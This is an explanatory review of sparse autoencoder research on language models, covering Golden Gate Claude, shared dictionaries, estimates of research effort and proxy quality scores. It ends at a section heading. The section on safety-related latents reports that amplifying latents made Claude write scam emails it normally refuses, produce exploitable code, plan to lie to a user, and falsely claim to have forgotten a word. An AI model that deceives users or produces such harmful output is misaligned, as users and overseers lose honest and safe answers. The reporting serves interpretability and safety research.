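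For each of four latents with simple labels, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, rated how well the text matched the label at about 1,000 firings. The match was very good when the latent fired strongly and less good when it fired weakly. A strong firing is therefore good evidence that the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active each time. They left further testing for later.

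### Golden Gate Claude

The team tested how a latent affected behaviour by setting it to a chosen strength, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged and letting the model continue. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

That same week the company put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

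Anthropic described the edit as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it on new examples. The demonstration showed a large audience that researchers had found a direction by looking at text, and that this direction had the predicted effect on a commercial model.

Golden Gate Claude was weaker evidence that steering was precise, because the altered model brought up the bridge in answer to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that interesting results usually required setting latents to values outside the range seen in ordinary text, while a value such as 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense. The researchers wanted to confirm that latents had the expected effects, and they acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared latents with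 other ways of steering.

### Latents related to safety

The same technique worked on latents with more serious subjects. The team found latents for backdoors in code, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and the desire to seize power. Raising the scam-email latent could make Claude write a scam email that it would normally refuse. Raising a latent for insecure code led it to write a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit. When the secrecy latent was set to five times its observed maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

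One case came closer to a practical use. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of this type cannot do so. A latent for internal conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The example is promising, but the researchers already knew that the original answer was false, and they did not test whether either latent could identify false answers in a large set of conversations.

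The team found most of the safety-related latents through deliberate searches. They usually wrote prompts about a subject and looked at which of the millions of latents responded, sometimes removing those that also responded to unrelated prompts. Such searches are useful, but they start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, so they provide little evidence that dictionaries would expose dangers nobody had thought of.

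Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warned readers not to conclude too much from these latents. The latents did not surprise them, since the model was trained on many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, and a model can represent lying without doing it. When people asked Claude about itself, latents for dangerous AI and for ghosts became active, but the model might use the dangerous-AI latent simply to explain that it is harmless. The important question was when such latents fire and how the model uses them. The researchers wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and hoped that others would find out.

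### First comparisons with simpler methods

Each company compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method at least once in 2024. The earliest comparison, in Google DeepMind's April update, tested steering. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda wrote that they chose steering partly because mechanistic interpretability was "not currently very useful for downstream applications on models". They used GPT-2 XL, an older open model. Their baseline was a published steering vector, computed by subtracting the model's activations on the word "Calm" from its activations on "Anger".

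They measured how often the steered model used angry words and how much the steering damaged its predictions on ordinary text. A single anger latent did better than the published vector on this trade-off. Results were mixed for a second vector, which made the model talk about weddings. A vector built from hand-picked latents was clearly worse than the original. The dictionary was still useful for finding that the original vector contained directions for blank spaces, which came from padding the prompts to equal length. Removing these directions improved the vector.

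The experiment was small and relied on counting words, but it measured side effects and included a baseline. It also suggested that a dictionary might be more useful for cleaning up a simple steering vector than for replacing it.

Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison on Claude. For each of seven concepts, they took one or two examples with the concept and one or two without, subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first, and adjusted the strength of the resulting vector by hand. The vector steered about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, which included secrecy, flattery and errors in code, only the latent worked.

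The result favours latents, but the comparison was set up in ways that helped them. The researchers had selected cases in which steering with a latent was already known to work, and they judged the outputs informally. The simple method also had only a handful of examples, while the dictionary had required a large training run. Templeton and colleagues noted that most practical applications would have more examples, and that simpler methods might then do as well or better. In their view, latents were mainly useful for suggesting concepts that nobody would have thought to specify.

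Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well latents and residual stream channels, the individual numbers in an activation, could detect concepts. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and found the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. These latents did better than the best single channels. That is a low bar, because there is little reason to expect one channel to carry a recognisable concept. Someone who wanted to solve such a task would train a linear probe on all the channels at once. The score served its intended purpose of checking whether dictionaries contained expected concepts, but it could not show that a dictionary was a better tool than a linear probe.

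OpenAI said in June that it hoped to use its latents to monitor and steer models, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models. In July, Google DeepMind's *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* invited researchers to apply for early access to its dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The company planned to publicly release hundreds of dictionaries within weeks, covering every layer of that model and of Gemma 2 2B.

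## Free dictionaries and shared tools

Google DeepMind released the promised dictionaries on 31 July 2024, under the name Gemma Scope. Until then, most researchers outside the large AI companies had studied sparse autoencoders on very small models, because they could afford to train dictionaries for those. Gemma Scope gave them free dictionaries for much larger models. Together with software that others had been building since the start of the year, it made dictionaries easy to work with. It also made testing a dictionary against simpler methods easier, though this still took far more work than using one.

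### Early releases for GPT-2 Small

Even before Gemma Scope, cost was not much of an obstacle to training dictionaries for small models. Bloom (2024) released 12 free dictionaries of about 25,000 latents each in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Joseph Bloom was then a trainee in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, and his mentors were Nanda and Conmy. A week earlier, training a dictionary of 50,000 latents had taken 20 hours and cost perhaps $10 in computing. Training one of the new, smaller dictionaries took three hours.

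Bloom suggested three starter projects for people who wanted to learn the method. They could study which latents fire together, look for latents that recur in neighbouring layers, or find cases where a latent's summary page is misleading. These projects are sensible, and the last one examines the tools critically, but all three are about the dictionaries themselves, and a newcomer could finish any of them without trying another method.

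Replacing GPT-2's activations with a reconstruction raised its loss from 3.3 to as much as 3.6. One reader commented that this was roughly the difference between a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. Bloom, who had called the reconstruction "pretty good," agreed that he should have said it was good compared with earlier attempts. Another reader tried to reproduce the figures with different code and got much worse ones. When Bloom loaded one of that reader's dictionaries, it also performed very badly. He traced this to a bias term that the two programs handled differently, which meant that a dictionary made with one could not simply be loaded into the other.

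### What Google DeepMind gave away

For larger models, the obstacle was the cost of training. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) noted that anyone could use linear probes and steering vectors, while sparse autoencoders could be so expensive and difficult to train that they limited what researchers attempted. They said they wanted to help the wider safety and interpretability communities understand models and make them safer. They wanted dictionaries at every layer so that people could trace how latents in one layer affect those in the next.

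| Model | Dictionary sizes at every layer | Further sizes, at selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,000 and 66,000 | 33,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,000 and 131,000 | 33,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131,000, at three layers |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | None | 16,000 and 131,000, at three layers |

In each layer of the two smaller models, the team trained dictionaries of two sizes at three places: the residual stream, the output of the MLP, and the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. That made 408 dictionaries across 68 layers. Most came in several versions with different levels of sparsity, which brought the total to more than 2,000. The main release had over 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

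The smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the largest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Lieberum and colleagues put the computing power at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the announcement compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Many training runs could reuse these activations, and storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once.

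Training a single dictionary with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's TPU chips once the activations were ready, since each training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds. Few academic groups could have repeated that for hundreds of dictionaries.

The dictionaries had weaknesses that affected everyone who used them. Reconstruction harmed the model's predictions most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, out of the kinds of text the team checked, probably because the training text was mainly English. Dictionaries from the base model transferred well to the chat version as measured by the model's loss, but less well as measured by how much of the activations they explained. Lieberum and colleagues published measurements of this kind for every dictionary.

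Their paper ends with 25 open problems, which Nanda compiled. Four concern practical tasks, such as detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training, and the team asks in the heading for comparison with "fair baselines". In another five, the team asks researchers to challenge the method itself, starting with whether it finds a model's true concepts. The team therefore requested the missing tests in the same paper that released the dictionaries, but researchers were free to choose from the other 16 problems instead, which included how latents split in larger dictionaries and how Gemma does addition.

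### Software for loading, reading and learning

The trouble Bloom and the commenter had exchanging dictionaries shows why a common format mattered. Decode Research's *SAELens*, a free library by Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, loads a dictionary in a few lines of code. The user specifies the release name, layer and size, and the library fetches the weights and sets up the encoder and decoder. It can also train new dictionaries and includes tutorials on both loading and training.

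A loaded dictionary has no labels, so a researcher still has to collect the text on which each latent fires. Neuronpedia, a website by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, collects this text in advance. Lin started it in 2023 as a reference work on GPT-2's neurons, with a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of them. In early 2024 he dropped the game, and in March he and Bloom relaunched the site for research on sparse autoencoders, with a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Each latent has a page with the text that activates it, an automatic label and a box for testing new sentences. By March 2025 the site held over 60 million latents and other directions from 11 models, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Visitors can search them by topic, and can steer some of the models without writing code.

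Google DeepMind also published a notebook on training its JumpReLU design and a tool for accessing Gemma's internal activations. Google PAIR, a group that makes public explainers, made a searchable map of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents. McDougall published exercises from ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, and suggested that others could just use the solutions as reference code.

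In October 2024, a group based at Fudan University released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, following Google DeepMind's similar release for Gemma. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covers four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with dictionaries of two sizes at each place. At one of the four places, the dictionaries are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. The group also released its training code and trained on public text, whereas Google's training text was proprietary. It wanted to spare others "redundant SAE training" and hoped the shared dictionaries would become a common language for the field.

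### From a download to a paper

With these tools, a newcomer who wanted to know how Gemma represents, say, tax law could proceed as follows:

1. Load a Gemma Scope dictionary with SAELens, or open it on Neuronpedia.
2. Search the labels for "tax" and pick the most promising latents.
3. Read the passages on which they fire, and type in new sentences about tax to see whether they fire again.
4. Strengthen or remove each latent and see whether the model's output changes as expected.
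5. Write up the latents that passed.

This is real research, and the hypothesis can fail at the third or fourth step. If it succeeds, the researcher knows that some latents relate to tax, which is a weak result when there were 131,000 to choose from. It does not show that these latents do better than a linear probe or a rewritten prompt, and none of the five steps requires either comparison.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) shows how little equipment such work requires. Its experiments used Neuronpedia's search and steering services on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each of 100 trials randomly picked one of three layers, one of 131,072 latents and a steering strength, then generated text with and without steering. Comparing the two outputs shows whether steering has an effect, but not whether another method would have had the same effect with fewer resources.

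People who used free dictionaries also didn't see what they had cost to train. A team that had to spend 15% of a model's training compute on dictionaries would want to know what it got for the money. For someone who downloads them, using a latent takes less effort than training a probe, which needs labelled data.

### Research followed the supply

The memorisation study used layers 9, 20 and 31, the only ones for which Google DeepMind had trained dictionaries on the chat model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also used layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B in *AxBench*, a comparison of methods for detecting concepts and steering. They wrote that they preferred models with ready-made dictionaries because this saved training costs, and they left out the 27B model because nobody had published labels for its latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose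 the dictionary for one experiment because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. The pattern continued after Gemma 2. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) scored latents at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model, the four depths at which Google DeepMind offers the widest choice of dictionaries (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*).

Studying what is available is reasonable, and results on the same dictionaries are easier to compare. But the available dictionaries influenced which questions researchers studied, as well as which layers. Once millions of latents were online with mediocre labels, writing better labels became a research problem. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposed a structured language for describing latents and tested it on Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries and Gemma Scope, using activation data from Neuronpedia. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a model to write the descriptions.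 The model labelled one Gemma latent as PHP code for hashing passwords and a Llama latent as the sleeves and necklines in sewing patterns. If dictionaries are useful to auditors, good labels would make them more useful, but labelling studies can make progress without establishing whether auditors benefit from dictionaries.

### The same dictionaries in critical tests

*Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) includes the question "what if SAEs suck?" Lin and Bloom answered that they were cautiously optimistic, but that if SAEs did turn out to be bad, they hoped the site would help people find out as soon as possible, for example by comparing SAEs with other techniques.

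The first such test used the free GPT-2 dictionaries. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether editing latents from four of them could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. It compared the latents with the model's own neurons and with directions learned by a supervised method. Two people could run this experiment because they did not have to train the dictionaries.

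Gemma Scope made the same kind of test possible on larger models. For each task, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and compared the matching latents with prompts, fine-tuning, probes and other methods. Their simpler methods learned from 144 examples per concept, which cost less than one cent to generate. Google DeepMind had already paid for the dictionaries, by far the most expensive part of the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope to test probes on 113 classification datasets, and repeated their main experiments with Llama Scope. All three teams found that the dictionaries generally did worse than simpler alternatives.

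Free dictionaries saved enthusiasts and critics the same amount of work, but critics had more left to do. A case study needs only a few good latents, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had to assemble their datasets, tune five kinds of baseline with ten settings each, and devise an impartial rule for choosing among methods. Understandably, such studies came later and were rarer. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier studies in which dictionaries had failed to help with a practical task, and three in which dictionaries had helped.

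The tests were also less separate than a count of papers suggests. Atticus Geiger worked on both the GPT-2 test and AxBench. Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped to produce Gemma Scope and then co-wrote the probing study, which is to their credit, since they were testing their own product.

Because researchers relied on other people's dictionaries, defenders of the method could also fairly reply that a poor result might be due to a particular dictionary or its labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, and Wu and colleagues thought this explained at least some of the poor performance. The objection applies less to the probing study, which chose latents by how strongly they responded to labelled examples and did not use the latents' own labels.

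Neuronpedia later also hosted the critics' work. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the site to let researchers compare the scores of hundreds of public dictionaries. After AxBench came out, Lin added a way to search and explore its concepts, which he described as an alternative to sparse autoencoder latents.

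## How much research effort went in

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers spent an estimated 90 to 450 working years on sparse autoencoders for language models, with about 200 a reasonable single guess. The range is wide because trainees and academics probably did at least half of the work, and nobody recorded their hours, so any total depends on assumptions about how long their projects took. Even a rough total helps in judging the episode, because half of a research field working on a promising method would need much more justification than a dozen people trying it for a year.

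### Papers and posts by year

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and a large archive of papers on language processing. They collected 199 records up to 12 October 2026 and kept 138 studies after removing duplicates and out-of-scope work. The forum LessWrong, where AI safety researchers often publish before or instead of writing a paper, also has a list of posts tagged *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*.

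| Year | Studies in the survey | Tagged posts on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 19 |
| 2024 | 18 | 105 |
| 2025 | 53 | 42 |
| 2026 | 66 (to October) | 10 (to April) |

The timing of the boom differs between the two columns, mostly because of how the survey dates its studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the year of the version they cite, so OpenAI's GPT-4 paper of June 2024 counts towards 2025, and the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues counts towards 2024. They also searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and they warn readers not to treat the figures as a growth curve.

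Forum posts keep their original dates, so they are a better guide to when people were doing the work. LessWrong users published 18, 24, 39 and 24 posts with the tag in the four quarters of 2024, and 18, 12, 6 and 6 in those of 2025. Informal interest peaked in the summer of 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, and had fallen by more than half before DeepMind's team published its negative results on 26 March 2025. Some of the fall may only be due to researchers moving from forum posts to conference papers. The count is also loose, because it includes beginners' tutorials, both a summary and the full version of the same report, and a post arguing that language models are probably not conscious.

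The survey leaves out many papers. Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to the 2025 edition of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and listed those that seemed relevant to interpretability. Of the first 97 titles on the list, 17 mention sparse autoencoders, almost as many as the survey includes for all of 2024. The list can't be used to estimate the share of interpretability papers about the method, because Rigg's search terms included "sparse" and "sae". It also includes papers that the conference later rejected. A keyword search of preprint titles and abstracts would give a more reliable count.

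By early 2025 the literature on sparse autoencoders was large enough to warrant a survey. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) called the method "particularly promising" on 7 March, less than three weeks before Google DeepMind's report.

Much of this literature was about the method itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues assigned each study one main topic. Of their 72 reviewed studies dating from 2023 to 2025, 35 were mainly about the design of dictionaries or methods for finding, describing and checking latents, while eight were mainly about safety and alignment. This imbalance doesn't prove that effort was wasted, since a method that does not yet work well needs research on its design. But it does make the number of papers a poor measure of how much researchers tried to use dictionaries for safety.

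### Teams at the AI companies

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* put the field of mechanistic interpretability at "perhaps 50 full time positions". Anthropic's own team had 17 people, ten of whom it had hired in 2023, and it expected to keep growing. One of its three main groups worked on dictionary learning, the team's name for training sparse autoencoders. The other two worked on attention and on circuits, or how parts of a model work together.

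A third of the team is a reasonable lower bound on Anthropic's commitment, and the real share was probably higher. Four of the nine entries in the April update are about dictionary learning, and the team had begun building circuits from latents. "Scaling Monosemanticity", published the next month, has 22 authors, more than the interpretability team had members in April. By 2025 the team had about 40 people.

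Google DeepMind's team was smaller and concentrated more heavily on the method. Its two main goals in April 2024 both concerned sparse autoencoders. Just 11 people account for all 33 author credits on its Gated and JumpReLU papers, its Gemma Scope paper and its March 2025 report. Eight of them co-wrote the March 2025 report, in which Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of the interpretability community had "invested a lot of our energy" in the method.

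OpenAI's effort is the hardest to estimate. Its GPT-4 paper has nine authors, including senior figures such as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who probably put in few of the hours. The public sources used here don't show how many people worked on interpretability at OpenAI or what share of their time went to dictionaries.

### Trainees and their mentors

Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA brought in many of the newcomers. Rigg marked five of the first 97 ICLR submissions as coming from MATS, and four of those five used sparse autoencoders. Five papers are far too few to represent a programme with many mentors and subjects, and Rigg's search terms favoured sparse autoencoder papers. Still, the result matches what people in the field remember.

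*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by the interpretability researcher agarriga, attributes a lot of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Because agarriga works in the field but did not follow the peak of the excitement in 2024 as it happened, this is an informed impression. Nanda was also among those asking whether the method worked. His 2024 talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, subtitled "Assessing the evidence", described the method as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work" and set out to review its biggest problems.

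Mentoring spreads a method quickly because one mentor's choice of topic can occupy several trainees at once, and some of them go on to mentor others. It also makes the hours hard to count, because some trainee projects never lead to a paper or forum post and so leave no trace. The best evidence would be complete project lists, sorted by method, from MATS and two similar programmes, SPAR and LASR Labs. Without them, the number of trainee projects is one of the weakest assumptions in the estimate.

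### Organisations built around the method

The largest commercial investment was in Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024 to build interpretability tools. It announced funding of $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025, and had about 29 staff in 2025. The $50 million came a few weeks after Google DeepMind's negative results, so investors put in most of their money when there was already public evidence against the method. The funding also paid for work other than sparse autoencoders, so the $57 million total is a poor measure of spending on them.

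OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. During the talks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, so the talks are weak evidence about the value of dictionaries in general.

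Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, was tiny by comparison, with about two staff. It started with the year's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Few grants are likely to have influenced the field as much per dollar, because much of the research outside the AI companies used those two tools. The size of that grant and a list of the other grants that funded work on the method would improve the spending estimate more than any other data.

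### Researcher-years, with the working

The table converts these figures into estimated years of full-time work from 2023 through 2025.

| Group | Low assumptions | Years | High assumptions | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A third of 74 staff-years | 25 | Two thirds of 74 staff-years | 49 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 people at half time for 15 months | 5 | 11 people at full time for 15 months | 14 |
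| OpenAI | 9 people for 4 months | 3 | 9 people for 12 months | 9 |
| Goodfire | A quarter of 33 staff-years | 8 | Three quarters of 33 staff-years | 25 |
| Decode Research | 2 people for 1 year | 2 | 2 people for 2 years | 4 |
| Trainees | 30 projects, 2 people each, 4 months | 20 | 100 projects, 2 people each, 6 months | 100 |
| Academics and independent researchers | 50 papers, 6 authors each, 1 month per author | 25 | 250 papers, 6 authors each, 2 months per author | 250 |
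| **Total** | | **88** | | **451** |

The figure of 74 staff-years for Anthropic is based on an assumed average team of 12 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The first two averages are interpolated from the 17 people on the team in April 2024 and the ten hired the year before. Goodfire's total of 33 is based on an assumed four staff-years in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The 15 months counted for Google DeepMind run from January 2024 to March 2025, which leaves out any work it did on the method in 2023.

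The figure of six authors per academic paper is typical of the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite. The one or two months per author is an average over everyone on the paper, since a lead author may work for six months while three others advise for a week. The low figure of 50 papers is the survey's 72 studies up to 2025, minus a rough allowance for those by companies and trainees. The high figure of 250 is a guess at how many more papers there were, and it affects the estimate more than anything else in the table. Reducing it to 150 would lower the high total by 100 person-years.

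The true total is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The single guess of about 200 is the geometric mean of the two totals, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A similar calculation gives a rough cost. If a year of staff time cost $300,000 to $600,000, including overheads, and a year of a trainee's or academic's time cost $50,000 to $100,000, the total was between $15 million and $96 million. These rates are assumptions too, and the total excludes computing, which was a large expense for the companies that trained the biggest dictionaries.

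### How large a share of the field

By a rough count in September 2025, organisations working on AI safety had about 620 technical staff, compared with about 300 in 2022. If growth was steady, they put in about 1,500 staff-years over the three years. The five organisations in the table account for 43 to 101 staff-years of work on sparse autoencoders, or 3 to 7% of that total.

Sparse autoencoders took up a much larger share of professional interpretability researchers' time. Organisations that specialised in interpretability had about 120 technical staff in 2025, and Google DeepMind's team had about ten more. If the average was 30 people in 2023 and 60 in 2024, the total for the three years is about 220 staff-years. The estimated share spent on sparse autoencoders is then between a fifth and nearly a half.

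Interpretability roughly fits the description of a field that committed itself to one method, but AI safety as a whole does not. Even within interpretability, the estimate implies that at least half of staff time went to other work. But the estimate covers only five organisations, and researchers elsewhere also used dictionaries, so the share of time spent on dictionary work could have been higher.

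The workforce figures count only people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they leave out many academics who do similar research under another name. A member of one university centre thought it had about 18 technical researchers, but the figures included only ten. If the workforce was larger than the count, the share that worked on sparse autoencoders was smaller. These comparisons leave trainees and academics out of both the sparse autoencoder count and the total workforce, because including them only in the first would overstate the method's share.

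### Where the count misleads

Counting the same people more than once is the easiest way to greatly overestimate the effort. Treating each author credit on Google DeepMind's four papers as a separate person would triple the apparent size of the team. Authors also overlap across organisations. The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues has 15 authors, including Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, who all signed Google DeepMind's March 2025 report. McDougall is also an author of Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity". The table avoids some of this double counting by using team sizes for the companies and an average number of months for everyone else, but a trainee project that became an academic paper may still appear in two rows.

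Safety funding did not pay for much of the academic work. The studies in the survey include work on medical coding, speech recognition and searching documents in several languages. Those researchers might never have considered working on AI safety, so they did not necessarily take time away from it. Without the row for academics and independent researchers, the estimate falls to between 63 and 201 years. That range is better for judging whether the AI safety community overinvested, although it leaves out some academics who did work on safety.

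Other papers used the method only in passing. One ICLR submission on Rigg's list proposed a new way to interpret a network from its weights alone, and used sparse autoencoder latents in one demonstration. A count of titles would omit that paper, and a count of abstracts might weigh it the same as a paper devoted to sparse autoencoders. Neither count measures how much of the researchers' time went into the method. The same applies to studies that used a latent downloaded from Neuronpedia but in which most of the effort went into something else.

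All of these errors make the estimate too high, or could. Leaving out unpublished work makes it too low. Researchers often abandon projects that fail, and a method with this many faults must have produced a good number of failures. The estimate also leaves out most of the time spent on courses, reading other people's papers and maintaining shared software.

### Before and after March 2025

Only effort that came before Google DeepMind's report can count as a commitment made before the tests. Under the table's assumptions, and if each organisation's 2025 work was spread evenly over the year, slightly more than 60% of staff time on the method came before the end of March 2025. All of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's time came before that date, while about two thirds of Goodfire's came after it. Of the 166 tagged forum posts from 2023 to 2025, 141 (85%) appeared before the day of the report.

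Many papers continued to appear afterwards. Lamsiyah and colleagues found more studies for roughly the first nine months of 2026 than for all of 2025, including 11 on speech and images, up from one the year before. Some of these papers describe work that was already under way when the negative results came out, since conference papers often take a year to appear. Others are new projects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), for instance, participants in a training scheme run by the company described a sparse autoencoder that takes as input the average activation over a whole turn of conversation.

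## The scores that stood in for a test of usefulness

Much of this work consisted of improving dictionaries, which required a way to measure their quality. Most papers relied on three proxy scores: how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations, how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations, and how well another model can explain the latents. All three are sensible measures, but a poor dictionary can score well on each of them.

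### Explained variance

The first score compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial guess:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average. Almost any dictionary can score higher by using more latents per token, so researchers compare designs at the same L0, usually by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these curves became the main evidence for new designs, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary.

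A dictionary can have a good curve without having the right directions. In the test on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9%. On an easier version of the data, in which all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it has to use exactly k latents on every token, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data without finding the true features.

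### Loss recovered

Some reconstruction errors matter more to the language model than others, so the second score measures their effect on its predictions:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss when it runs on reconstructed activations at one layer, and H₀ is its loss when researchers set those activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

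Comparing with zeroed activations inflates the score, as Gao and colleagues warned when they reported 98.2% for their GPT-4 dictionary. Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 raised its loss from 3.3 to as much as 3.6. If zeroing the activations left GPT-2 guessing at random among its 50,000 tokens, its loss would be 10.8, and the worst dictionary would score (3.6 − 10.8) / (3.3 − 10.8), or 0.96, even though it made the model clearly worse.

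### Automated interpretability ratings

Neither of these scores depends on whether people can understand the latents, so researchers tested that separately. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then checked whether the explanation predicted where the latent fires. Cunningham and colleagues used a method called simulation, in which a second model uses the explanation to predict the latent's strength on every token. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so later researchers mostly used two simpler tasks. In detection, a model reads the explanation and tries to pick out the passages where the latent fires. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on those tokens.

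SAEBench uses a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini explains each of 1,000 latents, then predicts whether the latent fires on each of 14 unlabelled passages. Two are the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, two more come from the rest of its range, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so scores on this test look higher than they should.

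Random passages also make it hard to catch an explanation that is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" got a high rating, because the rating depended mainly on covering the cases where the latent fires. Few random passages contain "stop", so the extra coverage barely lowered the rating. Gao and colleagues expected this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

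As a first step towards a fix, they converted the text on which a latent fires into word patterns with wildcards, and counted both kinds of error. For one latent, 97% of the patterns' matches were real firings, and the patterns covered 56% of the firings. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

### Weighting latents by how often they fire

Researchers usually average the ratings over all latents, which gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every second token. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent's rating s by its firing frequency f:

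weighted rating = (f₁s₁ + … + fₙsₙ) / (f₁ + … + fₙ)

They argued that someone who feeds the model a typical prompt and looks at which latents fire wants those latents to make sense. They illustrated the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary, in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words and only a few others rebuild the activation.

Suppose the activation has 1,000 numbers and the dictionary has 100,000 latents. 99,000 of the latents detect word pairs such as "prime minister" and are rated 1. The other 1,000 rebuild the activation, mean nothing to a reader and are rated 0. The plain average is 0.99. But each token completes only one word pair, so at most one clear latent fires on it, along with up to 1,000 meaningless ones. If all 1,001 fire, the weighted rating is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

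A glance at L0 would expose this dictionary, because about 1,000 latents fire on each token. Milder cases are harder to spot. L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, so it can be the same whether all the latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. Smith and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries do contain latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and that these often seem impossible to interpret. They largely eliminated them from JumpReLU by changing the sparsity penalty to

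λ × the sum of fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

This penalty is close to the ordinary one for rare latents but rises steeply for latents that fire more often than f₀. The altered dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well, so they looked slightly worse on the usual curve. Plain average ratings showed no clear pattern across designs and sparsity levels, but the weighted ratings showed latents becoming harder to interpret as L0 rose in nearly all the designs.

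Weighted ratings are useful for understanding ordinary text. They are less useful for auditing, because a latent for a rare but dangerous concept has almost no effect on the average.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

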